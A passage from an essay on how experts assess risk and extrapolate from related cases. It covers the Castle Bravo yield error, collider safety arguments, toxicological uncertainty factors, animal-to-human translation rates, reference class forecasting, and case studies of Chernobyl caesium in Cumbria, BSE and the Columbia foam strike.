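The usual explanation concerns the fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but the fast neutrons in the explosion split it and also produced tritium. Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a failed model because the designers understood the theory but left out a reaction.

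Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. The two Los Alamos physicists agree that scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated its tritium production through one reaction channel at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July the laboratory had raised the figure more than sixfold. But when they and their colleagues simulated Bravo with modern weapons codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but concede that the real reason may never be fully understood.

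Their article gives the result without the simulations, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust. Still, agreement between two laboratories' codes is better evidence than any offered for the old explanation, which had also circulated in internal Los Alamos documents. The test is still a good example of expert error because the yield was almost twice the top of the predicted range. But nobody can now say with confidence whether the theory, the model or the calculation was wrong.

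Bravo's designers had to predict a quantity. This was harder than the task of the ignition team, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who only had to show that one quantity stays below another. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, could have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6, but only at temperatures far above those in a real fireball.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

The same sort of question came up in public debate about particle colliders. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, or later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also feared that a collider might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

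Physicists based their answer mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth, some with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of the LHC's whole experimental program about a hundred thousand times, and the Sun has survived it about a billion times.

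The argument is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of what the collisions might produce, but it assumes that cosmic-ray collisions are like those in a collider. They differ in one respect. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so whatever it creates moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas two colliding beams can leave the same kind of object almost at rest.

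Dar, De Rujula and colleagues (1999) estimated the risk from strangelets by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any strangelets made there would slow down, end up inside new stars and eventually destroy them. Dar and colleagues used the number of stellar explosions that astronomers see to derive an upper limit on the risk from RHIC of two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one.

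The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, quotes Dar and colleagues as inferring that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years." Over that period, a risk of two in a billion per year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Two in a billion was only an upper limit on the annual risk, and the true risk may have been far lower, but that limit did not justify calling 500 million years of operation safe. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that both of the main RHIC safety papers contained serious errors that understated the risk.

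In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still concluded that the risk was very low, below one in a trillion per year.

### The guess inside the formula

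The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A) times P(not A) must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 percent. They think it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

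That seems too demanding. Even if the safety review contained a mistake, a disaster would require the LHC to create a black hole that lasted and grew quickly. A physicist could reasonably think this much less likely than 0.15 percent, but another could disagree, and the total risk depends heavily on who is right. In the example of the one-in-a-billion study, a P(X|not A) of 1 in 10 gives a total of about 1 in 100,000, while 1 in a million gives a total barely above the stated figure. The formula can't correct a bad estimate, but it does show that the stated figure is not the whole risk and that people should be arguing about P(X|not A).

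A flaw in a safety argument could mean that the true risk is lower than stated, or that it is higher. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be higher by far more than that.

Another worry is that the formula could inflate any fear, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Defending the LHC, the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed similarly joked that there was a minuscule chance the collider would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had a particular process in mind and, under published theories, the LHC might create black holes.

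Asking for a mechanism rules out the pencil and the dragons, but people can invent mechanisms too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this problem, Pascal's mugging, in which someone claims a harm so vast that even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh everything else. The paper answers this partly by considering who is raising the concern. That helps with cranks, but not when qualified people disagree about whether the mechanism is real.

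The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should take the estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 percent chance that one in a million is right. The average probability is still about one in ten million. But not all tiny probabilities are suspect. The odds of winning a lottery can be well below one in a million, and people trust them because the rules fix the odds and anyone can check them against the results of many draws.

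### More than one argument

The most useful response to a possible flaw in a safety argument is a second argument that doesn't share it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But both can fail together if they share a weakness, such as reliance on a mistaken theory.

Theory predicts that any black holes made by the LHC would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody had observed when Ellis and colleagues wrote. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays and would now contain many of them, apparently without harm. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge and still not evaporate. Ellis and colleagues observe that the two processes rest on very similar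 principles, so if evaporation failed, the loss of charge would probably fail too. This dependence helps the safety case, because the argument from charge becomes stronger if the argument from evaporation fails.

The last layer assumes that both earlier layers fail. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes, and cosmic rays have been hitting them for a very long time. If such black holes grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long before the stars reached the ages that astronomers observe. This argument relies on astronomy and on how black holes absorb matter, and very little on the theory of evaporation.

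Ord and colleagues praise this structure, but they did not want the review to settle the question. Four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and Johnson doubts that anyone could have found disinterested experts, because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wanted a separate group to play devil's advocate and look for ways things could go wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend an opposing team, with both sides criticizing each other's work and revising their estimates. Such a team would probably have to come from the same profession, and could therefore catch the review team's own mistakes more easily than mistakes common to the whole field.

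## How experts extrapolate from related cases

The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders is an extrapolation. Physicists chose cosmic rays as the source case and identified collision energy as the feature that might produce a disaster. They checked that the target case, a collider, did not exceed cosmic rays in collision energy. Because a collider's products move more slowly, they also considered denser stars, and then applied the conclusion to the Earth.

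Most extrapolations need the same steps, though few experts write them all down. The hardest step is usually checking the target, because people extrapolate mainly when they cannot study it directly.

### Which similarities matter

Philosophers would call the cosmic-ray argument an argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the general form: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too.

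The strength of an argument from a related case depends more on whether the similarities bear on the conclusion than on how many there are. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Doubling the list would not have made his conclusion much more likely, since nobody knew whether any of these features had anything to do with life. A case with more similarities can even provide weaker support. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but early Mars is the better candidate because the extra similarity is the cold, which hinders life.

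Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes a different test, which sets two conditions for a good analogical argument. First, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected, in the source case, to the feature the expert wants to carry over. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference that would break it.

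A discovery from 1934 meets both conditions. The pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine, hoping to find a drug against spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Because morphine relieves pain, he guessed meperidine would too, and tests on animals and eventually people confirmed this. Reid's argument fails the first condition because he had no account of how moons or rotation helped produce life on Earth.

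Bartha's conditions also show which objections to an analogy are worth making. Many differences between freeways and city streets do not affect whether a self-driving car's record on one applies to the other. A critic makes a stronger objection by finding one difference that does, such as a construction closure that the car fails to recognize, than by listing many irrelevant ones.

An expert who knows little about the target may find the second condition easy to meet, because they will know of no critical differences. This does little harm if the purpose is to decide what to investigate. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so he thought it might attract lightning as well, and he concluded, "Let the experiment be made." But a risk assessment needs a probability, and an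 analogy can justify an experiment without giving one. Easwaran, reviewing *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in areas they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Those are also the areas where an expert is least likely to notice a critical difference.

### Adjusting for a different population

Experts can do better than judging likeness when they have measured the source well and know how the target differs. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine researchers who run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

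P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. The expression do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment rather than letting people choose it. The asterisk marks the target population. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula.

Suppose a drug harms 1 percent of people under 60 and 10 percent of people over 60. In a source population that is 90 percent young, the overall rate of harm is

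0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If half of the target population is young, its rate should be

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

An expert who carried over the 1.9 percent without adjusting it would understate the harm by a factor of almost three, even though every measurement in the source was correct.

The adjustment fails if the populations also differ in something that nobody measured. Suppose the drug harms 30 percent of older people with heart disease but only 5 percent of other older people. If a fifth of the older people in the source have heart disease, the average risk for older people there is 10 percent, as before. If three-fifths of the older people in the target have it, their average risk is 20 percent, and the overall rate in the target is 10.5 percent. An analyst who recorded only age would still calculate 5.5 percent and could not detect the mistake from the age data.

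A stand-in for the missing feature doesn't always help. In another example from Pearl and Bareinboim, the researchers have no data on age, only on language skills, which vary with age but do not affect how people respond to the treatment. Language scores in New York differ from those in Los Angeles. If New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If they are the same age and just learn the language earlier, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The scores fit both explanations, so the researchers need to know from some other source why they differ.

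Reweighting also assumes that a feature works the same way in both places. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives the example of extra lessons for schoolchildren. In one place, the lessons help pupils review what they learned in class. In another, classmates look down on the pupils who need them, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse on tests. An analyst who adjusted only for how many pupils take extra lessons could even get the direction of the change wrong.

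Pearl and Bareinboim think researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Listing things that might go wrong looks prudent, while stating an assumption attracts criticism. The formula at least makes the assumption explicit, so anyone who doubts the 5.5 percent can ask why we should believe that people of the same age face the same risk in both populations.

### The extrapolator's circle

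An expert may need to study the target closely to show that the source is a good guide to it. But a study that close might also reveal what the expert wanted to know about the target, making the source unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

One way to justify extrapolation is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where experts know least, because they will then know of no reasons against it.

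Steel's solution is to compare only parts of the process. Suppose a cause works through a chain of stages. An expert who understands the chain in the source can work out where the target is most likely to differ and examine it there. The most useful stages to compare are late ones that the whole effect has to pass through. If the effect reaches such a stage in the target as it does in the source, any earlier differences did not block it, so the expert doesn't have to find them.

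His main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that mold produces in food. They cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice, so it mattered which animal was the better guide to humans. People who had eaten aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many people in the same populations carried hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically test the effect by feeding aflatoxins to volunteers.

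Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans break down aflatoxins. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second phase only mice neutralized the poison very effectively. In the livers of live rats, a product of the poison attached to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually high rates of one mutation. The same mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Researchers could therefore conclude, without first knowing whether aflatoxins cause cancer in people, that rats were a better model for humans than mice.

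This method improves on counting similarities, though Trott points out that part of the evidence compared living rats with human cells in a dish, which might differ for reasons unrelated to species. Khosrowi has a more serious doubt, about whether the method can predict the effects of policies. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether the aflatoxins had caused the cancer. Someone planning a policy has to predict an effect that has not yet happened in the target population.

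Khosrowi illustrates this with insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce malaria if people sleep under them. In some places people have used them as fishing nets instead. Health records from a region that has never had bed nets cannot show how its residents will use them, and handing out nets to find out means running the experiment in the target region. Khosrowi suggests studying whatever parts one can. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free net. The mosquito test might give a firm result, but the residents' answers would be much less reliable, since people may misjudge or misreport what they will do. The extrapolation would therefore still depend on judgment at the point where it is most likely to fail.

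Introducing something new can also change the target itself. Steel cites an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone gained, including the poor, who worked in the fields for wages. But two crops a year required quick harvests, and landowners came to prefer renting machines to hiring laborers. Wages fell, and landowners cut back on the feasts and bonuses they had used to keep workers loyal. An economist who understood the village perfectly before the project could still have predicted the project's effects wrongly.

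### Dividing by a hundred

Toxicologists have to set limits for far more chemicals than anyone can trace through the body stage by stage, so for most chemicals they allow for differences between animals and people, and from one person to another, without identifying those differences. They give animals a range of doses, find the highest dose that causes no observable harm, and divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals. They divide by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the daily limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult.

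The factor of 100 is older than the reasons toxicologists now give for it. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* traces it to Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration, who proposed it in 1954. They set the number arbitrarily, according to Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. It was meant to cover differences between species, differences between people, and the possibility that chemicals in food might make one another more harmful. Between the 1970s and early 1980s, regulators came to treat it as a factor of ten for differences between species multiplied by a factor of ten for differences between people. They dropped the allowance for mixtures but kept the total at 100.

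Later work split each factor of ten in two. *Advancing understanding of human variability through toxicokinetic modeling, in vitro-in vivo extrapolation* gives the current factor for species as 4 for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical, times 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react to it. The factor for individuals is split into the same two parts, at about 3.2 each. A toxicologist who has measured one of these parts for a particular chemical can replace that part of the default and keep the rest. But Renwick, the toxicologist who first proposed such a split, had very little data. He based his allowance for differences in how people process chemicals on one artificial sweetener and six drugs. Martin and colleagues report that he chose parts that multiply to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants." His tentative estimates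 of the overall factor needed ranged from 1.2 to 7,500.

The starting dose is also uncertain, because a dose with no observed effect can still have an effect. If a dose harms 10 percent of rats, there is a 35 percent chance that none will be harmed in a group of 10, but only about a half-percent chance in a group of 50. Smaller studies are therefore more likely to miss the harm, which leads to a higher limit for people. Martin and colleagues note that some "no-effect" doses have been associated with effects as large as 25 percent. They describe an alternative called the benchmark dose. Toxicologists fit a curve to the data, estimate the dose that would cause a chosen level of harm, and use the low end of the range of uncertainty, so a poor study tends to produce a stricter limit rather than a higher one.

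The safety of a hundredth of the no-effect dose depends on how harm changes with dose at levels too low to test, as in Weinberg's example of mice and X-rays. Toxicologists often aim for a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. Suppose the no-effect dose actually harms 10 percent of animals, and people are exactly as sensitive as the animals. If harm is proportional to dose, a hundredth of the dose harms 1 person in 1,000, which is 100 times the goal. If harm grows with the square of the dose, it harms 1 in 100,000, which meets the goal. If there is a threshold below which the chemical is harmless, it may harm nobody. Martin and colleagues say that many curves fit the animal data equally well but give very different risks at low doses. They conclude that nobody can say whether the factor of 100 gives the intended protection, and that it is a mistake to call it a worst-case assumption.

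Regulators know that the number has a weak basis. In October 2026 the European Food Safety Authority updated its advice to its assessors in Bennekou, Allende and colleagues' *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026). The guidance keeps the factor of 100 because regulators worldwide use it and changing it would need international agreement, but recommends that an international expert group examine its basis. It also tells assessors to use good data on the specific chemical wherever they exist. The factor is defensible as a convention, since regulators need some margin and cannot wait for a full study of every chemical, but a limit calculated this way is not an estimate of how many people would be harmed at that dose.

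### How often animal results hold in people

Medicine provides a partial test of extrapolation from animals, because researchers eventually try some of the treatments on people. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), the broadest count so far, draws on 122 reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Of the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old, half had reached some kind of human study, 40 percent had reached a randomized trial and 5 percent had been approved.

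Some of the 95 percent of therapies that fail do so for lack of money, because of manufacturing problems or because of badly designed trials. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026) argues for replacing animal experiments, but it warns against treating the figure as the error rate of animal studies. Judging whether success in animals is informative also requires knowing how often therapies that fail in animals would work in people, and researchers seldom try those. Animal studies that raised an untested idea's chance of becoming an approved treatment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 would be very useful, but they would be useless if the chance were 1 in 20 without them.

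Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 percent "concordance" between animal and human results, but this figure is an average of ratios, not the share of therapies on which animal and human studies agreed. For each of 62 therapies, they divided the proportion of human studies with positive results by the proportion of animal studies with positive results, and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one therapy succeeds in 80 percent of animal studies and 40 percent of human ones, while another does the reverse. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and the method would average them to 1 if both counted equally, which implies perfect agreement even though the animal and human results differed by a factor of two for both therapies. The raw counts are more informative. Results were positive in 79 percent of the animal studies, 62 percent of the human studies and 50 percent of the randomized trials, so the success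 rate fell as the tests became stricter.

Earlier attempts to directly measure agreement between animal and human results were small. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such work, describes one comparison of six treatments in which the results agreed for three.

Some of the failures have causes we would expect from the transport formula. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Experimenters could correct both differences without changing species. Other causes are harder to foresee. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in animals and in people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents do not carry.

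Better animal studies might therefore close part of the gap. Sueur doubts this because more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller benefits. That is good evidence that earlier studies exaggerated the benefits, but it doesn't show that the smaller estimates are poor guides to the benefits in people, and they could well be more accurate.

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined treatments for sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, that researchers had tested in rodents and rabbits between 1990 and 2010. Of 83 drugs with enough evidence from people to classify, 3 (3.6 percent) were the first of their kind to win approval for the injury tested in animals. Another 4 won approval with qualifications, for example because similar drugs had come first. Counting those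 raises the rate to 8 percent. A further 29 had approval for some other condition, which is little evidence of whether the animal model of the injury was any good. The 3.6 percent isn't directly comparable to Ineichen and colleagues' 5 percent, because it leaves out drugs that never reached people. Of the therapies in their count that did reach people, about 10 percent won approval.

### Choosing a reference class

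An expert can use such figures to forecast without analyzing the new case. Suppose a new cancer therapy has just worked in mice. Five percent of past therapies won approval, but Ineichen and colleagues also give a rate of 20 percent for cancer therapies alone. Each group is a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. The new therapy belongs to both, so the forecast changes by a factor of four depending on which one the expert picks. The logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the reference class problem.

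Narrowing the class makes its cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them from which to estimate a rate. The 20 percent for cancer is 3 therapies out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 45 percent. For mental disorders the count is 0 out of 16, which does not show that success is impossible. If the true rate were 5 percent, 16 failures in a row would happen 44 percent of the time. An expert who kept narrowing the class would be left with only the new therapy, which has no record. The choice of class also mattered for the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, which looked too low against the record of the world's reactors and about right against that of American ones.

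No general rule determines which class of past cases to use, but even an imperfect class can improve on a forecast made from the details of a plan. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in the 1970s that planners are too optimistic because they think about how their own project will unfold and ignore how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed their suggestion into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, finds out how far each exceeded its budget, and raises the new budget by enough to have covered the overrun in, say, 80 percent of them.

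Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested the procedure on real projects against the usual methods, which build a forecast from the project's own plan or progress. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time, but its estimates can still be far too low. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost £320 million. Reviewers who used a reference class estimated that the city would need a budget of £400 million to have an 80 percent chance of not exceeding it. The trams that opened in 2014, on a somewhat different route, cost £776 million.

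Many questions lack a large set of completed past cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a method that needs only a few. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as possible, rates how similar each is to the new one, and notes which of the possible outcomes each would imply. An administrator then applies a fixed rule to these answers to produce the forecast, so the expert cannot pick whichever analogy supports a conclusion already reached.

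They tried this on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict the parties' decisions. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Those using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, rising to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That last group may simply have known more about conflicts, so the method may not fully explain their higher accuracy.

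The similarity ratings in this method seem to have helped, even though they are overall impressions, the kind of evidence that Bartha's conditions are meant to replace. Listing several cases may make it harder for experts to rely on the first one that comes to mind. But the test covered only eight conflicts, and the experts were wrong more often than right even with the method.

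## Four extrapolations examined: three failures and a success

Success rates give some idea of how often extrapolations fail. To show more of how extrapolation works and how it fails, this section examines four well-documented cases involving radioactive sheep, mad cow disease, a damaged space shuttle and the Covid-19 vaccines. In each, experts knew a source case well and needed an answer about a target they had not yet studied.

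### Caesium on the Cumbrian fells

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England, where farmers graze sheep. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On June 20 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, but said the ban would last only about three weeks. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne draws on long interviews with the farmers to describe what went wrong.

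Part of the forecast was well founded. A lamb that takes in no more caesium loses half of what is in its body about every 12 days, so about 30 percent is left after three weeks. Any such lamb that started at less than about 3.4 times the legal limit would then be fit to sell.

However, the lambs had to stop taking in caesium, and the scientists expected this because of studies of alkaline clay soils. Clay binds caesium chemically, so roots cannot take it up again once rain has washed it off the grass. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants kept absorbing it and lambs kept eating it. When a lamb's intake is steady, the caesium in its body settles at the level where daily intake equals daily loss, and it stays there however long the farmer waits. Researchers had studied peat, but only for physical properties such as erosion.

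The scientific literature already contained a warning. D. A. Barber reported in *Nature* in 1964 that organic matter in soil increases the amount of caesium plants take up. Some ecologists also told Wynne that they had known what would happen and had told the government, which ignored them.

The farmers did not know the chemistry of peat and could not have corrected the forecast, but they knew why the advice that came with it would fail. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys, but hill farms have so little valley grass that, as one farmer put it, the flock would reduce it to "a desert in days." One official mentioned straw as feed, which sheep won't eat. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a clay mineral, bentonite, would keep caesium out of the grass. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, and the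 scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. Scientists still expected the levels to fall soon and advised farmers to hold on to their lambs. Some who did lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. The soil error became clear about two years later, and the last restrictions in Britain ended only in 2012.

Many farmers came to believe that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex with a long record of secrecy. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes clearly showed it came from Chernobyl. They later conceded that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers who thought none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong, but the scientists had again overstated their certainty.

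### BSE and the record of scrapie

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British vets first recognized in 1986. In 1988 the government appointed a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood to advise whether the disease threatened people. The group reported in February 1989. According to a summary given to Parliament that month and printed in Hansard, the working party called the risk to people remote and pointed out that sheep in Britain had had a related disease, scrapie, for over 200 years without any evidence that people had caught it.

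Generations of people had eaten sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the similar disease in humans, was about as common in countries without scrapie as in countries with it. This was strong evidence that scrapie does not infect people. To apply it to BSE, the working party had to assume that BSE would be no more able than scrapie to infect people. Government scientists thought BSE was scrapie that cattle had caught from feed containing the remains of infected sheep. The judge Lord Phillips, who led the later public inquiry, said that this theory "was reassuring because scrapie does not infect humans." The Independent's *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'* reports that he rejected the theory and called BSE a new and more potent disease.

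He may have been too sure about its origin. Huor and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of classical BSE from atypical/Nor98 scrapie*, passed a rare form of scrapie through mice carrying the cattle version of the protein involved, and obtained an agent like that of BSE. The reasoning of 1989 was still flawed, because if BSE did begin in sheep, it changed as it passed through cattle, and the long record of people eating mutton safely was not evidence that the changed form was safe.

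Researchers already knew in the 1980s that passing such an agent through a new species can change which animals it infects. The working party added that if its assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious." In May 1990, vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat. This was a stronger warning, because cats were not known to catch scrapie.

Ministers and officials kept citing the Southwood report for years as if it had settled the question. In November 1989 the government banned the use in human food of the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, but slaughterhouses did not always remove them properly. On March 20, 1996, ministers announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for a new form of CJD in ten people, most of them young. This form of CJD has killed 178 people in Britain. The Phillips inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied,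 because it had believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

The comparison with scrapie was a good guide to how cattle caught BSE, even though it was misleading about whether people could. Thinking of BSE as a scrapie-type disease helped investigators to suspect feed, and in July 1988 the government banned feeding ruminant protein to cattle and sheep, before anyone had proved that feed was responsible. Cases kept rising until 1992 because BSE takes years to develop, then fell steeply.

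### The foam that hit Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers at Boeing, a contractor, estimated the foam's size and speed from film. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls these estimates remarkably accurate. The engineers then had to work out what the foam had done to the wing. Heat-resistant tiles covered the wing's underside, and panels of reinforced carbon formed its leading edge.

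For the tiles they used an equation called Crater, which other engineers had developed in 1966 for micrometeoroids and later adapted to the shuttle. Leaving out the terms for density and strength, it makes the depth of the damage proportional to

*d* × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3)

where *L* and *d* are the length and diameter of the debris, *V* is its speed straight into the tile, and *V*\* is the speed it needs to break the tile's hard coating. Tests had confirmed that Crater's predictions were, if anything, too high, but only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's best estimate is that the foam was 400 times larger, at 1,200 cubic inches. The foam's speed, density and proportions were all within the equation's limits. Its diameter, at 6 inches, was three times the maximum.

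Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles. The Boeing engineers' January 23 results slides, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), list a predicted depth of 4.7 inches at one spot where the tile was at most 2.8 inches thick. The engineers discounted this because Crater ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile and had overpredicted the damage in the small tests, so they regarded it as conservative.

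The same slides give a reason to doubt that Crater would also overpredict damage from a larger piece of foam. Small pieces often failed to break the tile's coating, and Crater had predicted damage in some tests where there was none. At 720 feet per second and an angle of 13 degrees, the foam's speed perpendicular to the tile was about 162 feet per second. A 3-cubic-inch piece would have bounced off at that speed, because by the engineers' figures it needs 208 feet per second to break the coating. For a piece of 1,920 cubic inches, their highest estimate of the foam's size, they put the threshold at only 33 feet per second. They also noted that foam can do significant damage once it is through the coating. The coating had made Crater look conservative in tests with small pieces, but it would have given little protection against the large one.

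The foam had in fact hit the leading edge, for which the engineers had even less data. Nobody had tested foam against the carbon panels there, so they used a similar equation based on ice. It predicted that an impact at 20 degrees would cause damage 0.28 inches deep, more than the panel's thickness of 0.233 inches. Their study of the foam's possible paths included one that struck the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is softer than ice, they judged that the panel would survive. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

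The warnings in this case are unusually easy to find. One slide states that the flight condition is "significantly outside of test database." The last slide still concludes "safe return indicated even with significant tile damage," subject to a thermal analysis the team had not finished. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

Managers were also relying on the shuttle's record. After an earlier loss of foam, NASA had justified further flights partly by arguing that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reread this argument during Columbia's flight and called it "lousy" in an email. She was right, because even if the risk of dangerous damage had been 1 in 40 per flight, there would have been about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in 112 flights.

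As Columbia returned to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through a breach in the leading edge. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died. That summer investigators fired a block of foam at a carbon panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. The board's chairman said the test gave "a very high degree of confidence" in the cause, Spaceflight Now reported.

### Holding the spike protein in shape

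Coronaviruses use the spike protein on their surface to enter cells. Like a loaded spring, the spike has one shape before it meets a cell and snaps into a very different one as the virus fuses with the cell. The antibodies that block infection best mostly recognize the first shape, but spikes made in the laboratory tend to snap into the second.

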